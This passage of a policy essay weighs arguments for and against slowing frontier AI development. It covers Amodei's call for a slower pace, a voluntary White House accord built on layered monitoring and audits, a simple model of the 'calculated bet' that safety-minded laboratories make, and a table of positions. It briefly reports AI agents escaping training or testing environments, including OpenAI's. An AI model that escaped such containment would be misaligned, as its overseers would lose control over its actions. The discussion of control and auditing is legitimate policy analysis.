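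In the November essay, Amodei also applies both kinds of objection to the proposed remedy, writing that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a pause, and they do not show that countries could not agree on one. In his own plan, he hopes for an agreement with China. An agreement on speed may be harder to check than a complete stop, because inspectors would have to measure how fast each side was improving rather than just check whether anyone was training a large model.

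### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

Trump's argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. If they are right, a one-year slowdown by American companies alone would give up the lead, and only an agreement that included China could avoid this. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft and unauthorised copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic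 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would help if chips are what China lacks, but they are also likely to make China less willing to reach an agreement.

The argument for racing to build superintelligence depends on step 5, that people can make the result good, just as much as the laboratories' optimism does. If nobody could control an American superintelligence, building it first would not be a victory for the United States.

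On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is not a new law, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

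The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord specifies no single method of testing. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

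These measures could catch careless engineering, such as a testing environment from which agents can escape. The accord comes close to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators but omits his request for a slower pace. A company could follow all four layers while doubling its rate of progress. It could also break its promise without legal penalty, although according to the text, reproduced by the conservative site The Western Journal, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

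Meta's Zuckerberg praised the accord in a post that The Western Journal also prints. He said that every major American laboratory had committed to "robust internal controls" and several layers of audits, and called this a significant positive step that should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended. His argument leaves out the pace of development. Controls deserve some trust, but how much depends on whether auditors can keep up with what they are auditing, and Amodei wants to slow down because they may not be able to.

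On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose an official definition within sixty days. The change could make the debate harder to follow. If the new name covers ordinary chatbots, a call to prohibit superintelligence will sound like a call to ban products that millions of people use every day, and its supporters will need another term for the systems they want to prohibit.

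### Building what one fears

Several companies say that advanced AI is near and could be catastrophic, yet they are building it. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have laboratories that care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

A simple model shows what the bet depends on. Let *s* be the chance that the careful company builds the first superintelligence. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it, and *c* the lower risk if the careful company does. Finally, let *a* be the extra risk that one more competitor creates for everyone by making the race faster. Joining the race reduces the total risk only if

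s × (r − c) > a.

If *s* is 40 per cent, *r* is 20 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, the left side is 4 percentage points, so the company does good by joining only if it adds less than 4 points to the danger. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The company has to estimate all four quantities itself, and it is likely to be too optimistic about its own care.

Amodei would add the benefit of a "Race to the Top", described in his November essay, in which one company's good practices pressure the others into copying them. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. In the model, if this pressure lowers the rivals' risk from 20 to 18 per cent, Anthropic could add up to 5.2 points and still do good overall. OpenAI's decision to copy Anthropic's commitment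 on evaluators is a real example of such influence.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practice. This is a bad exchange if even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, as thezvi believes. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from second place, though with less force. A careful laboratory could therefore stay slightly behind and keep much of its influence. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission, but an outsider would need to know how often it did the opposite.

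Anyone who thinks his rivals are worse can make the same bet. In 2015, Russell and Tegmark welcomed the founding of OpenAI as a billion-dollar investment in beneficial AI. According to Lawfare, Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough. He then co-founded Anthropic. Each laboratory founded to be safer also added a competitor. If every founder slightly overestimates how careful he is, a series of well-meant bets can leave everyone in more danger.

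The argument depends heavily on the claim that powerful AI is "coming regardless". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement is "not inevitable". Both claims could be true, since powerful AI might arrive without improving itself. But if the companies predicting powerful AI are also building it, their forecast is partly a statement of their own plans.

Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is hard to reconcile with the bet, which compares Anthropic's risk with its rivals' and so would favour carrying on at a 90 per cent risk of disaster if the rivals' risk was 95 per cent. Someone who would stop at 90 per cent must therefore think that building AI is wrong above a certain risk, even if others will build it anyway. That view is respectable, but it leaves open why the limit is so high and who checks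 whether the company has reached it.

A more ordinary worry is that the call for a slowdown is financially motivated. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible share offering when Amodei called for a slower pace. An industry-wide slowdown would also tend to preserve the leaders' advantage over smaller companies. But letting outsiders examine its training methods brings a company some burden and embarrassment, which is some evidence of its sincerity. Musk publicly backed Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expected research to continue at its present speed and thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from misuse of the new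 models, but not from agents that escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's did.

### Positions and the evidence that would change them

The numbers in the table refer to the six steps: superintelligence is possible (1), it can be built (2), it would improve quickly (3), it will arrive within decades (4), it can be good (5), and it is worth pursuing (6). Few of the people in the table have said exactly what would change their minds, so most of the last column is inferred from their arguments.

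| Position | Steps accepted | Steps denied or doubted | Policy sought | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will become far more capable | 1 as usually stated; 3 and 4 as sudden changes in society | Resilience; no general limits on who may develop AI | AI takes over high-risk work within a few years, or clearly beats trained teams at political forecasting |
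| Atkinson in 2015 | 1, as a distant possibility | 4 | No campaign about long-term dangers | Good reason to think that superhuman AI is near |
| Critics who put present harms first | None required | 4, usually | Laws on surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs | Serious damage from an uncontrolled system that such laws could not have prevented |
| *AI is not normal technology* | AI is unlike earlier technologies | That slowing down would make us safer | Keep developing, especially defences | Proof that rivals are slowing down too |
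| Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | 1 and 2, perhaps soon | 5 under present conditions; 6 for now | Prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Amodei | 1 to 4; 5 if developers are careful | 6 at full speed | Evaluators, legal speed limits and a slower pace | Reason to believe that nobody can build AI safely, in which case he says Anthropic would stop |
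| The Trump administration | 6, to stay ahead of China | That a good result requires slowing down | Voluntary controls and audits | A disaster that audits failed to prevent, or a binding agreement with China |
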